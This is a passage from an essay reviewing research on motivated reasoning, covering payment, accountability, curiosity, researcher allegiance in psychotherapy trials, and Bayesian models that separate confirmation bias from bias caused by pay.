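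Prior, Sood and Khanna considered their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". If people privately know the facts, they can use them when they vote. Caplan objects that nobody pays voters to be accurate, so an election resembles the unpaid condition in these experiments, and it hardly matters whether voters are insincere or lazy.

Robbett and Matthews (2018) came close to testing this directly. Everyone in their experiment could earn money for correct answers to political questions. Some were paid based only on their own answers, while others voted in groups and were paid only if the majority was right, so one wrong answer might make no difference. According to Malka and Adelman, the gap between the parties' answers was about 5 percentage points among people who decided alone and about 13 among voters. Voters were also 12 points less likely to give a correct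 answer that was awkward for their party.

This supports Caplan's claim that people indulge their loyalties more when their answer probably won't matter. But decisive voters might still misjudge the facts. The gaps were small in both groups because the researchers had chosen mild questions, and Stein and colleagues found that most of the disagreement remained even when each person's earnings depended entirely on their own answers. A decisive voter would also make mistakes like those of the students in Nairobi.

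Knowing the facts would not always change a vote either. Malka and Adelman describe a study by Bisgaard in which people often accepted economic news that was awkward for their party, but changed their minds about whether the government was responsible for the economy. For example, a Republican can accept that unemployment fell under a Democratic president and still say the president had nothing to do with it.

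### Having to justify an answer

Accountability means expecting to justify one's judgement to others. It puts a person's reputation at stake instead of money, and it can motivate them to be accurate or to reach a particular conclusion, depending on what the audience wants to hear.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and racial quotas in university admissions and hiring. They promised some participants confidentiality. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a stranger, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before giving an opinion, and the other half gave an opinion first.

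The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone torn between punishing terrible crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion given first | Opinion, thoughts written first (7 = most liberal) |
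|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| **Unknown views** | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| **Liberal** | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| **Conservative** | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and who knew the stranger's politics, moved their opinions towards the stranger's. Those who didn't know the stranger's politics couldn't conform, so they tried to anticipate objections from every side, and their thinking was the most complex in the experiment. But when people had already given an opinion, expecting to defend it made their thinking simpler, and they spent their effort on reasons why they were right. Denmark's experienced councillors, who became more biased when they had to justify their answers, may have reacted in the same way, since they had been defending their positions for years.

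Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be almost automatic, but people who gave their opinions straight away didn't clearly conform. Those who conformed had several minutes to think first. They may have imagined the stranger's arguments and been persuaded by some of them, in which case their beliefs changed as well as what they said. The arguments they wrote down explained only part of the shift, so some of it may have been tact.

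More complex reasoning is not necessarily more accurate, and the death penalty has no agreed correct answer to check it against. Tetlock's experiments on known errors provide better evidence. People who expected to justify their judgements paid more attention to evidence that contradicted their first impressions. Tetlock and Kim found that such people were also less overconfident when predicting other people's behaviour. By contrast, Tetlock and colleagues note that making a task more important can make overconfidence worse. Expecting questions gives people a reason to look for weaknesses in their first idea. If they know only that a lot depends on the answer, they may concentrate harder on that idea instead.

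Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People should also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. The audience should be interested in how they reached their judgement, not only in the result.

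Few audiences meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Beck in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Some people match their opinions to the audience's only while it is present. The North Carolina judges' sentences changed back in this way when the judges sat outside their home districts. Other people's opinions really do move closer to those of the people around them, without their noticing.

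People at work can also put what their audience wants ahead of accuracy. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. For example, a market researcher might tell the account manager about the customers who liked the slogan and leave out the ones who mocked it.

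*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviews 266 experiments. The most common effect of accountability was that people took longer to decide, which is similar to what Enke's team found with money. The extra time helps only if people use it to look for their own mistakes.

After American intelligence agencies failed to predict the attacks of September 2001 and wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, critics called for more accountability. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns that accountability won't solve every problem and recommends testing any new scheme in controlled trials first. An analyst who knows which conclusion the president favours is in a similar position to the participants who knew they would be talking to a conservative.

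Elections don't fit Lerner and Tetlock's conditions well. Politicians pay pollsters to find out what their audience thinks, and they have usually committed to a position long before anyone asks them to defend it. Voters vote in secret and don't have to justify their choices to anyone.

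## Are people who want the truth for its own sake less biased?

Payment and accountability have to come from someone else. A person who wants to know the answer needs neither, and Peirce thought that science depended on such people. It is difficult to test whether they reason more fairly, because experimenters can randomly assign payments but not a love of truth. Researchers usually measure how much of it people already have, then check whether those with more are less biased.

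### Three partial measures

Psychologists call the enjoyment of hard thinking "need for cognition". Jettinghoff (2025) used a questionnaire that measures something very similar in *Believe What You Will*, a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia. One of its statements is "Thinking is not my idea of an enjoyable activity", and people score higher the more they disagree. The score measures whether people like thinking, but not what they use it for, so a barrister who loves building a case for whoever hires her would score very high.

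Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own opinions and to revise them when one finds it. On one questionnaire, people count as open-minded if they disagree that "Whether something feels true is more important than evidence". But this only asks people what they approve of, and they can sincerely approve of following the evidence without noticing when they fail to. It is also fairly obvious which answer sounds better.

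Dan Kahan and his collaborators designed their Science Curiosity Scale partly to avoid such flattering answers. His Cultural Cognition Project defines science curiosity as a lasting motivation to seek scientific information for personal pleasure. For *Measuring Interest in Science* (2016), Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues gave 2,267 American adults what looked like a marketing survey. Participants reported how closely they followed news about scientific discoveries and whether they had read a book about science in the past year, and answered similar questions about sport, religion and business. They also chose a story to read about science, entertainment, sport or finance, knowing they would have to answer questions about it.

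Everyone then saw a ten-minute documentary clip about the evolution of colour vision, which half of them could switch off. Curiosity scores predicted people's interest in the clip better than a test of their scientific reasoning did, so the scale seems to measure a real appetite for science. That appetite may not extend to other subjects. An amateur astronomer, for example, may have no wish to find out whether his pension fund is any good. The scale also misses Yudkowsky's dutiful truth-seeker, who investigates because she thinks she should, and it doesn't measure how fairly people weigh what they read.

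### Surprising headlines

The main evidence on curiosity and bias comes from a survey and an experiment in *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* (Kahan, Landrum and colleagues, 2017). In the survey, 2,500 Americans said whether there was solid evidence that humans are warming the planet (summarised by Landrum and Kahan, 2018, in *Effective Climate Communication*). Liberal Democrats who knew more about science were more likely to agree that there was, while conservative Republicans who knew more were less likely to. But more curious people were more likely to agree whatever their politics.

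In his Scientific American article *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, Kahan reports that disagreement also grows with actively open-minded thinking. If so, two of the measures that should identify people who want the truth for its own sake give opposite results.

The survey doesn't show that curiosity removes political bias. If curiosity raises acceptance of climate change equally among Democrats and Republicans, the gap between them stays the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Curiosity About Science Helps to Offset Political Biases* says that the gap shrank as curiosity rose. Kahan was more cautious in the Cultural Cognition Project blog post *Science curiosity and identity-protective cognition*. He wrote that curiosity was interesting only because it did not magnify polarisation, and that as far as he could tell it did not eliminate polarisation.

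The experiment tested whether curious people choose to read evidence against their own side. According to Kahan's account for the Cultural Cognition Project, people saw two headlines and picked the story that interested them more. One headline supported the view that humans are changing the climate, and the other cast doubt on it. The researchers varied which headline was presented as surprising. In one pair, the unsurprising headline reported "still more evidence" that global warming had slowed, and the surprising one reported that Arctic ice was melting faster than scientists expected. In the other pair, the unsurprising headline linked warming to extreme weather, and the surprising one reported that ice was increasing in the Antarctic.

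People low in curiosity tended to pick the story that suited their politics. Moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious people to pick a story that went against their politics. The margin of error was 19 points, so the true difference could plausibly range from 13 to 51 points. Landrum and Kahan describe an experiment with 3,000 people, but Kahan gives a sample of 750 for the headline task, presumably because only some participants did it.

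Curious people seem to have been drawn to surprise rather than to opposing evidence. This is useful when the surprise contradicts their own side. But a curious conservative might skip the fifth dull report that the planet is warming, although five such reports are better evidence than one startling one. The result also concerns only which story people chose. Someone may open an unwelcome story and then find fault with every line, as with the lobbyist who reads her opponents' reports.

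Later work has mostly tested the scale, not the headline experiment. *Reducing the administrative demands of the science curiosity scale*, which Kahan co-wrote, found that a four-question version performed well in three national surveys. In *Evaluating the Psychometric Validity of Science Curiosity*, Simila (2026) asked whether science curiosity is a separate trait or just part of general curiosity. Undergraduates' scores correlated with traits such as openness and intellectual humility, but none of these traits predicted science curiosity once the others were taken into account. The sample was too small to settle the question. An independent replication of the headline experiment, ideally on a subject other than climate change, would help more.

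### Able thinkers on their own side

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, who study rational thinking, use the term "myside bias" for judging evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions and attitudes. They class it as a kind of confirmation bias. People can show this bias even when nobody is paying them to reach a particular conclusion.

In one experiment, students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 per cent said the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the car it actually described, and 51 per cent said Germany should ban it. None of the students had anything to gain from either answer.

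The cleverer students showed as much of this double standard as the others. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed this experiment and many like it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, and found that the size of the bias had very little to do with intelligence. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to admit the risks of alcohol. On 15 such issues, where people's own position affected their answers, the bias was never smaller in the more intelligent group.

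Most participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general public, and this smaller variation can hide a relationship. But several of the correlations were zero, which is lower than one would expect even among students.

Intelligence does help when people know that they should ignore their opinions. For example, the argument "Everything people smoke is good for their health, and people smoke cigarettes, so cigarettes are good for their health" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises. When researchers tell people to judge only whether a conclusion follows, more intelligent people do better. Participants in the car experiment didn't get this instruction, and people usually don't get it in ordinary life.

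A love of truth might supply the missing warning by leading a person to ask whether she would say the same about a Ford. But in a 2007 paper on beliefs like the smokers', Stanovich and West found that bias was also largely unrelated to thinking dispositions, which include open-mindedness and need for cognition. Kahan's finding is gloomier, since he thinks able and open-minded people become more partisan. Neither finding suggests that scoring well on questionnaires about these traits offers much protection against bias.

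### Who thinks belief should follow evidence alone?

Jettinghoff asked people what they think beliefs should be based on. He told them to consider only claims that can be proven correct or incorrect, such as whether there is a gender pay gap, and not whether such a gap is bad. They rated statements about four possible grounds for belief: accuracy, morality, loyalty to a group and feelings. One statement was "I think it's important for people to believe things that make them feel good".

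Participants' answers fell into three patterns, which reappeared in seven samples. "Empiricists", who made up between 10 and 35 per cent of each sample, put accuracy first and mostly rejected other grounds for belief. "Moralists" thought morality should count too, and that a person has some reason not to believe a factual claim if it supports an immoral view. "Indiscriminates" gave morality and feelings about as much weight as accuracy, and were more open than the others to following their group.

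In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people need to feel objective, so they must hide their bias from themselves. This is hard to apply to people who think it is fine to believe something because it is comforting, since they have no need to hide their bias.

Jettinghoff tested whether people live up to these principles in two experiments, each with just over 1,260 Americans. Participants rated how useful a skill was, either emotional or analytic intelligence, then took a test of it and guessed how well they had done compared with other people. Half were told they had scored 20 percentile points higher than they guessed, and half 20 points lower. Then they all rated the skill's usefulness again.

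People who have just done badly at a skill have a motive to decide that it is not worth much. Only the indiscriminates clearly did this. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the skill about a quarter of a point higher after good news than after bad news in the first experiment, and about a sixth of a point higher in the second. For empiricists and moralists, the difference was close to zero in both experiments.

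The next two experiments gave people a stronger reason to be biased. Participants chose between two explanations for why the United States imprisons black people at a higher rate than white people: an unjust system, or black people's own bad decisions. They then read five weak pieces of information, such as the opinion of one police officer or one teacher, each supporting one side or the other. For each piece, they said whether it was evidence that "a perfectly logical truth seeker would use".

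Empiricists were now as biased as moralists. In the first of these experiments, with 1,185 people, empiricists' odds of accepting a piece of information as evidence were about 6.6 times as high if it supported their view, compared with 2.7 times for indiscriminates. If both groups accepted an unwelcome anecdote 20 per cent of the time, empiricists would accept a welcome one 62 per cent of the time and indiscriminates 40 per cent. The second experiment, with 1,247 people, gave a similar ranking, though the difference between empiricists and indiscriminates was borderline and could be due to chance. People who said they had stayed rational and logical during the task were no less biased than those who didn't.

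The indiscriminates looked fairer mainly because they more readily accepted unwelcome anecdotes, so their standards were low for both sides. Jettinghoff suggests that empiricists may also feel more threatened by unwelcome evidence. If you think your beliefs must fit the evidence, you have to dispose of evidence that doesn't fit.

"Empiricist" may also be a misleading name for someone who wants the truth for its own sake. In a sample that matched the American population on sex, party and education, empiricists endorsed accuracy less strongly than the other two groups did. They stood out instead for rejecting other grounds for belief. In all four experiments, people answered the questions about principles after they had received their test results or judged the anecdotes, so some of them may have adjusted their stated principles to suit what they had just done.

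### Therapies and their believers

Scientists should be a good test of Peirce's hopes, since many chose a poorly paid career because they wanted to find something out. Research on psychotherapy shows how closely belief in an idea can be associated with favourable results for it, even when no company pays for them. A researcher's preference for one kind of therapy is called allegiance.

Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite an early estimate by Lester Luborsky and colleagues, who reported in 1999 that researchers' allegiance to a therapy explained 69 per cent of the variance in the outcomes of studies comparing therapies. Someone who knew which therapy the researchers favoured could have predicted most of the differences between results without knowing anything about the patients.

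Later estimates are much smaller. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, about 7 per cent. They also found that the correlation depended on whether the meta-analysts believed that allegiance causes bias, so allegiance seems to affect research on allegiance too.

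Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 trials, most of which compared a therapy with a waiting list, usual care or something similar. They counted a trial as allegiant if, for example, one of its researchers had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. The odds ratio in favour of therapy was 1.31 times as large in allegiant trials as in the others, with a plausible range from 1.03 to 1.66. Suppose 30 per cent of patients recover without therapy, and 46 per cent recover with it in non-allegiant trials. In allegiant trials, about 53 per cent would recover with it.

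The effect did not clearly appear for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied kind, or in trials that checked whether therapists were delivering the treatment properly. It was well above average, at 2.39, where a researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, although only six of the meta-analyses contributed to that figure.

Researchers' allegiance to a therapy may be a result of the evidence for it rather than a cause. A psychologist who has seen a therapy succeed in three trials has good reason to prefer it, and it will probably succeed in the fourth. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012) by looking only at comparisons between therapies that work about equally well, in this case different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic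 stress disorder. If researchers' preferences merely reflected which therapy was better, they should not have predicted the results of these 29 comparisons, but they explained 12 per cent of the variance.

That is decent evidence that allegiance affects results, but it may not do so by affecting anyone's reasoning. Therapists might pick up the researchers' enthusiasm and try harder with the favoured treatment than with its rival. Patients given the favoured treatment really would do better, and the researchers would report this accurately. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes this possibility when discussing another meta-analysis, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, which covered 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The link between allegiance and outcome was stronger in studies with weaker methods,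 as we would expect if the rival therapy had not been given a fair chance.

These researchers may also have a stake in the result. Dragioti and colleagues call allegiance a non-financial conflict of interest, but someone who invents a therapy may also sell the manual, run the training courses and owe her professorship to it. The effect was stronger than average for researchers who had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, and they probably had both the strongest belief and the most to lose. Belief and interest are also hard to separate because a person is unlikely to spend ten years developing a therapy that she thinks is useless. Separating them would require inventors who gain nothing if their therapy succeeds, and such inventors must be rare.

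*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis of humanistic therapy, recommends trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. This remedy works whichever motive causes the bias, because it gives both therapies a committed supporter without requiring anyone to be impartial.

### Does pay spoil curiosity?

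If curiosity has some value, paying curious people could do harm by weakening it. In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing with felt-tip pens, which they already enjoyed. A week or two later, when the pens were available but no certificate was offered, these children spent about half as much time drawing as the others. Children who had received the certificate as a surprise did not lose interest, so the loss apparently came from being promised a reward for drawing.

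Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments of this kind in 1999. They looked mainly at how long people spent on an activity after the reward had stopped, when they were free to do something else. Rewards for taking part reduced that time by 0.40 standard deviations, and rewards for doing the activity well reduced it by 0.28. Praise increased it by 0.33. Other psychologists disputed how general the harm was. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded in an earlier review that rewards did not reduce interest overall, and that the harm was limited to rewards that people expected and received regardless of how well they did.

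A bonus for accuracy rewards good performance, so it should be among the less harmful kinds of reward. Also, the harm appears after the payments stop. A forecaster whose employer pays her for accuracy every month may never reach that point, though she might stop forecasting for fun at weekends.

These experiments measured how long people persisted and how interesting they said the task was. A 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford came closer to studying reasoning. It covered 183 studies of performance in school, work and physical tasks, with more than 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not there were incentives. It predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted how much work they did.

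Good work can still be biased. A student who loves her subject may get a high mark for an essay that ignores every argument against her thesis. None of these reviews measured whether people weighed evidence more fairly when they were interested, or less fairly after being paid.

### Motives that nobody assigned

Almost all the evidence on people who want the truth for its own sake comes from comparing people who already differ. Those who score high on science curiosity may also be better educated, more open or less attached to a political party, and any of these could explain why they choose different headlines. Statistical adjustments can account only for differences that were measured. *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, a recent set of studies on people who value rationality, has the same limitation and acknowledges that it cannot show what causes what.

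The evidence on pay is stronger in this respect, because experimenters can randomly assign people to receive commissions or accuracy bonuses. But those experiments rarely record how curious participants were beforehand. No published experiment seems to have compared curious, unpaid people with incurious, well-paid ones on the same evidence. A fairly cheap experiment could measure curiosity first, then offer some participants a commission for reaching a particular answer, some a bonus for accuracy and the rest a flat fee. If Peirce was right, the commission should sway the curious people least, and the bonus should barely improve their accuracy because they were already trying to be right.

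Even this experiment would measure participants' curiosity rather than randomly assign it. Researchers could perhaps create curiosity in a random half of the participants, for instance by promising only them the answer to a puzzle. Landrum and Kahan say they are still working out how to stimulate curiosity and make it last. Curiosity about a puzzle may fade within hours, while Peirce's scientist was supposed to keep wanting the answer for years.

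## Can the effect of outside pressure be told apart from confirmation bias?

Researchers can assign pay at random, but not curiosity, so the effect of pay should be easier to isolate. But it rarely is outside experiments, because people with a stake in a claim usually believed it already. A geologist at a small mining company will lose her job if its only site holds no gold, so she has reason to hope it does. But she probably joined because she thought the site was promising. If she gives too little weight to a disappointing drill sample, her salary may have biased her, or she may be favouring what she already thought, as Wason's participants did when they had nothing to gain.

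The way to get a better judgement depends on the cause of the bias. If it is her salary, the company could hire an outsider for a flat fee. If it is her existing opinion, hiring an outsider will help only if that person starts with a different opinion.

Her answer alone won't show whether her salary or confirmation bias affected it, because both can have the same effect in the weight formula. Suppose she puts the odds of gold at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and the sample is half as likely if there is gold as if there isn't. If she updates honestly, she ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If confirmation bias multiplies her odds by a w of 1.5, she ends at 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. She also ends at 69 per cent if she has no confirmation bias but her salary gives her the same w. An honest colleague who was surer of the site to begin with, at 4.5 to 1, would end there too.

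Now suppose the company also employs a sceptic, who puts the odds of gold at 1 to 3. Confirmation bias makes him too pessimistic, so his w for that bias is 1/1.5. His salary still gives him a reason to hope for gold, so his w for the bias from his salary is 1.5.

| | Believer (75% before the sample) | Sceptic (25% before the sample) |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest updating** | 60% | 14% |
| **Confirmation bias only** | 69% | 10% |
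| **Bias from pay only** | 69% | 20% |

An observer can tell the effect of outside pressure from confirmation bias in the sceptic's case, because his belief and his salary favour opposite conclusions. But the observer has to know where the sceptic started, since an honest geologist who began at 33 per cent would also finish at 20.

### What determines the likelihood ratio

Kahan distinguishes the two biases by whether a prior or an outside goal determines the likelihood ratio. A person whose prior only partly influences the ratio will still reach the truth, but more slowly.

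As he warned, the goal may also have produced the prior belief. If the geologist had never heard of the site before the company hired her, her salary may have created the opinion she now seems to be defending.

His remedy is to study subjects on which people have no opinion yet. They then have no existing belief to confirm, but their wishes can still affect their reasoning. Kahan's team chose nanotechnology as such a subject in 2009. Experiments that assign payments at random do much the same. In Mayraz's experiment, for example, the "farmers" had no view about a wheat price until they saw the chart.

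An experimenter can easily give someone a commission but can't change which party they are loyal to. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola notes wide agreement that a clean test must manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet managed this for politics.

Kahan also thinks that many studies misread stubbornness as bias. A person who still holds her opinion after reading contrary evidence may have given that evidence full weight and become less confident. If she has heard the argument many times before, she has already taken it into account, and hearing it again from an experimenter should hardly change her view.

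### When a wish works like a different prior

Even a complete record of someone's opinions may not be enough. The political scientist Andrew Little has argued that people who think a claim likely because they want it to be true can respond to new information just as people with good earlier evidence for it would. Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, builds on Little's work and gives the argument a compact form. He assumes that people trade the accuracy of a belief against how much they would like to hold it. Their best compromise is

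motivated belief in a state ∝ honest belief in it × e^v

where v measures how much they would like that state to be the true one, and ∝ means "is proportional to". With only two states, gold and no gold, this becomes the weight formula, and w is e raised to the difference between the two values of v. A w of 1.5 corresponds to a difference of about 0.41.

Updating by Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Suppose the geologist's honest odds are 2 to 1, and she multiplies them by 1.5 whenever she reports them. She says 3 to 1. After a bad sample her honest odds fall to 1 to 1, and she says 1.5 to 1. After another they fall to 0.5 to 1, and she says 0.75 to 1. An honest geologist who started at 3 to 1 would give the same three answers, and more drilling would never show which of the two was honest.

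The equivalence holds only if the wish affects the total once. If it skews her reading of every new sample, as with Qiao's example of the investor who misjudged trial after trial, her answers keep moving further from an honest person's. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, concede that a motive which affects only the prior is "nearly impossible to detect by any design". They add that such a motive also does less harm, because people who start from different priors and then judge the evidence honestly will eventually agree.

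In most studies, nobody knows the right likelihood ratio. A newspaper report about an immigrant's crime, unlike a drill sample, doesn't come with statistics for estimating it. *Bayesian or biased?* similarly argues that experiments on political reasoning tend to record people's worldviews rather than their more specific priors, and that they lack a direct comparison with an unbiased standard.

Distrust of a source doesn't prove bias either. In Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, wanting one thing to be true also distorts related beliefs, such as how reliable a newspaper is. The geologist who wants gold may therefore decide that the laboratory is careless. But an honest geologist with excellent reasons to expect gold would suspect the laboratory too.

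Lilley and Wheaton (2024) judged people by their own standards, comparing how far they changed their beliefs when the same information was presented as a fact and as a hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their beliefs less when the information was real, particularly when it was unfavourable. A strong prior alone doesn't explain this, because it should affect both answers. However, people who consider a hypothetical have agreed to treat it as true, whereas they are free to doubt a real report. Lilley and Wheaton point out that it can be rational to discard information that is far from one's prior.

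### A financial reason to hope

In *Confirmation bias with motivated beliefs*, Charness and Dave (2017) used money to make some participants want a particular answer. Participants had to work out from imperfect signals which of two states they were in. Those in one role stood to earn more in one of the states, while those in the other role would earn the same in both.

The people with a preferred state deviated less from Bayes' rule than those without one. They still gave extra weight to information that confirmed what they thought, so the financial interest reduced their overall error without removing confirmation bias.

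This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a stake can bring people closer to Bayes' rule on average while also biasing them in their own favour. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2022) counts the experiment among those in which people updated more from good news than from bad, and also notes that people in experiments like this generally react too little to evidence. Suppose that people without a stake respond half as strongly as Bayes' rule requires. If a stake raises the response to welcome news to nine-tenths and leaves the response to unwelcome news at half, people with the stake will be closer to Bayes' rule on average, but also biased. The money may instead have made people in the experiment concentrate. But since a biasing stake can also reduce the average error, that error is a poor measure of what money does to judgement.

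### Too high or too low?

Thaler's solution was to give people news from which an honest reasoner would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans guessed the answers to numerical questions on nine political topics, including crime, gun laws and upward mobility. Each guess was a median, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they had to judge which.

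Suppose a Republican guesses 200 for a figure on violent crime after refugees arrived, which means she sees an even chance that the true figure is higher. She then receives a message that it is higher. True News would send this message if the figure is higher and Fake News would send it if the figure is lower, so by her own estimate each would send it half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she has learned nothing about the source. The weight formula reduces to posterior odds = prior odds × w, and any change in her trust must come from w.

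It cannot come from her existing opinion, because her guess already reflects that opinion. A Democrat might guess 120 for the same question and receive a message about 120. Each message fits its recipient's beliefs just as well as the opposite message would have.

People nevertheless thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. If their trust moved equally far up and down from 50 per cent, w was about 1.2 in each direction. Thaler found a clear effect on eight of the nine topics and repeated the main result with new participants a year later. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell between the two levels, so people seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little.

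The design depends on people reporting their medians honestly. If the Republican privately thinks 250 is the more likely figure but says 200 to sound moderate, she has a good reason to believe the answer is higher than 200. Thaler checked for misreported medians and lopsided beliefs, and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the results.

The motive here is party loyalty rather than pay. Not every reason to prefer an answer seems to be enough to produce motivated reasoning. Thaler used the same method to find out which questions produce it, and titled the paper *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Researchers could easily add money to the design by paying half the participants more if the true answer turned out to be high. If that half then trusted "higher" messages more than the other half did, neither their priors nor their politics could explain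 the difference.

### Reading with a side to argue

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that works with ordinary political information, for which nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio. They used the before-and-after design from the experiments on lawsuits and commissions. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person learns two things does not affect her final beliefs.

In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. For each proposal, people saw two politicians from one party who supported it, two from the other party who opposed it, and a reason for or against it. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposal when their own party's politicians supported it. They also rated reasons that matched their existing views as more persuasive. An honest person who trusts her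 party and her own judgement would behave the same way, yet many studies would count both results as bias.

The order in which people saw the reason and the politicians' support made no clear difference. If party loyalty had affected how people read the reason, the politicians' support should have mattered more when people saw it first. The results were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than one point in the effect of that support.

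In the second experiment, another 1,500 people were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against each proposal. Among those who learned their side after reading four pieces of information, people arguing in favour were about 7 points more willing to vote for the proposal than those arguing against. Among those who learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points. About half of the extra difference emerged while they were reading.

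Confirmation bias could produce such an order effect if a woman who learns that she must defend a proposal starts to like it at once, then reads everything else in the light of her new opinion. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The politicians' support also changed people's opinions, by a similar amount, but did not change how they took in the reason that followed. A new opinion was apparently not enough to bias their reading, though they read only one reason rather than four pieces of information.

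A wish to believe may not be necessary either, as the debaters' one-sided search for arguments suggested. Little and Nunnari cite Zhang and Rand, who found that paying people to attend to certain information had a similar effect to giving them a side to argue.

### Two biases in one person

Most experiments test for one bias at a time. Liu (2024), in *Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, proposed a model that allows for both confirmation bias and a bias toward what a person prefers. In the model, the ratio of a person's beliefs in any two states is the ratio that Bayes' rule requires, multiplied by a bias. The bias toward a state grows with how likely she already thought it was and with how much she prefers it.

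Liu's example is a teacher who sees evidence that someone is not very clever. She can be fairly objective about a stranger. If the person is a respected researcher, her prior makes her hesitate to accept the evidence, and if he is also her friend, she has a further reason to play it down. But if he is a friend with a poor reputation, her prior makes the evidence easier to accept, while her affection still gives her a reason to play it down.

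The same thing can happen to the geologists. Suppose each has a weight of 1.5 for confirmation bias and another of 1.5 for pay. The believer's odds become 3 × 1/2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77 per cent. The sceptic's two weights cancel, so he ends at 14 per cent, which is the honest answer. He has both biases, but anyone who checked his work would conclude that he was impartial.

A researcher who had both geologists' answers, and knew what their honest answers would have been, could work out the two weights. The believer's odds are 2.25 times the honest odds, and the sceptic's are equal to the honest odds, a ratio of 1. Multiplying the two ratios cancels confirmation bias, which raises one and lowers the other, and leaves the square of the weight for pay. The product is 2.25, so the weight for pay is 1.5. Dividing the believer's ratio by the sceptic's cancels pay, which raises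 both, and leaves the square of the weight for confirmation bias. The quotient is also 2.25, so that weight is 1.5 too. This works only if each bias is equally strong in both geologists.

In Liu's own experiment, 183 people updated their beliefs about political and neutral questions. They showed both biases, but individuals differed a great deal. The bias from preferences was stronger in the later rounds, when people were also answering faster. Studies that mix the two biases may therefore find different amounts of each depending on how tired the participants are.

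Another approach is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The two often differ, since someone can support a generous benefit but suspect that it does little good. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy. Some rated them without knowing the study's results, which gave the researchers a baseline. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings.

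Hutmacher and colleagues call this a first step, because measuring a belief and a wish does not show where either came from. People may believe a policy works because they want it to, or they may want the policy because they sincerely believe it works.

Real events sometimes lead people to expect what they don't want. *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* reports a survey during the pandemic in which people with pessimistic expectations were much more likely to prefer articles with pessimistic headlines. People rated the article they received as less reliable if it wasn't one they had preferred. Presumably almost nobody wanted the pandemic to get worse, so confirmation bias explains the choice better than wishful thinking does. But someone who had cancelled a wedding might have partly wanted to read that this was the right decision.

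### Wanting a rule to be false

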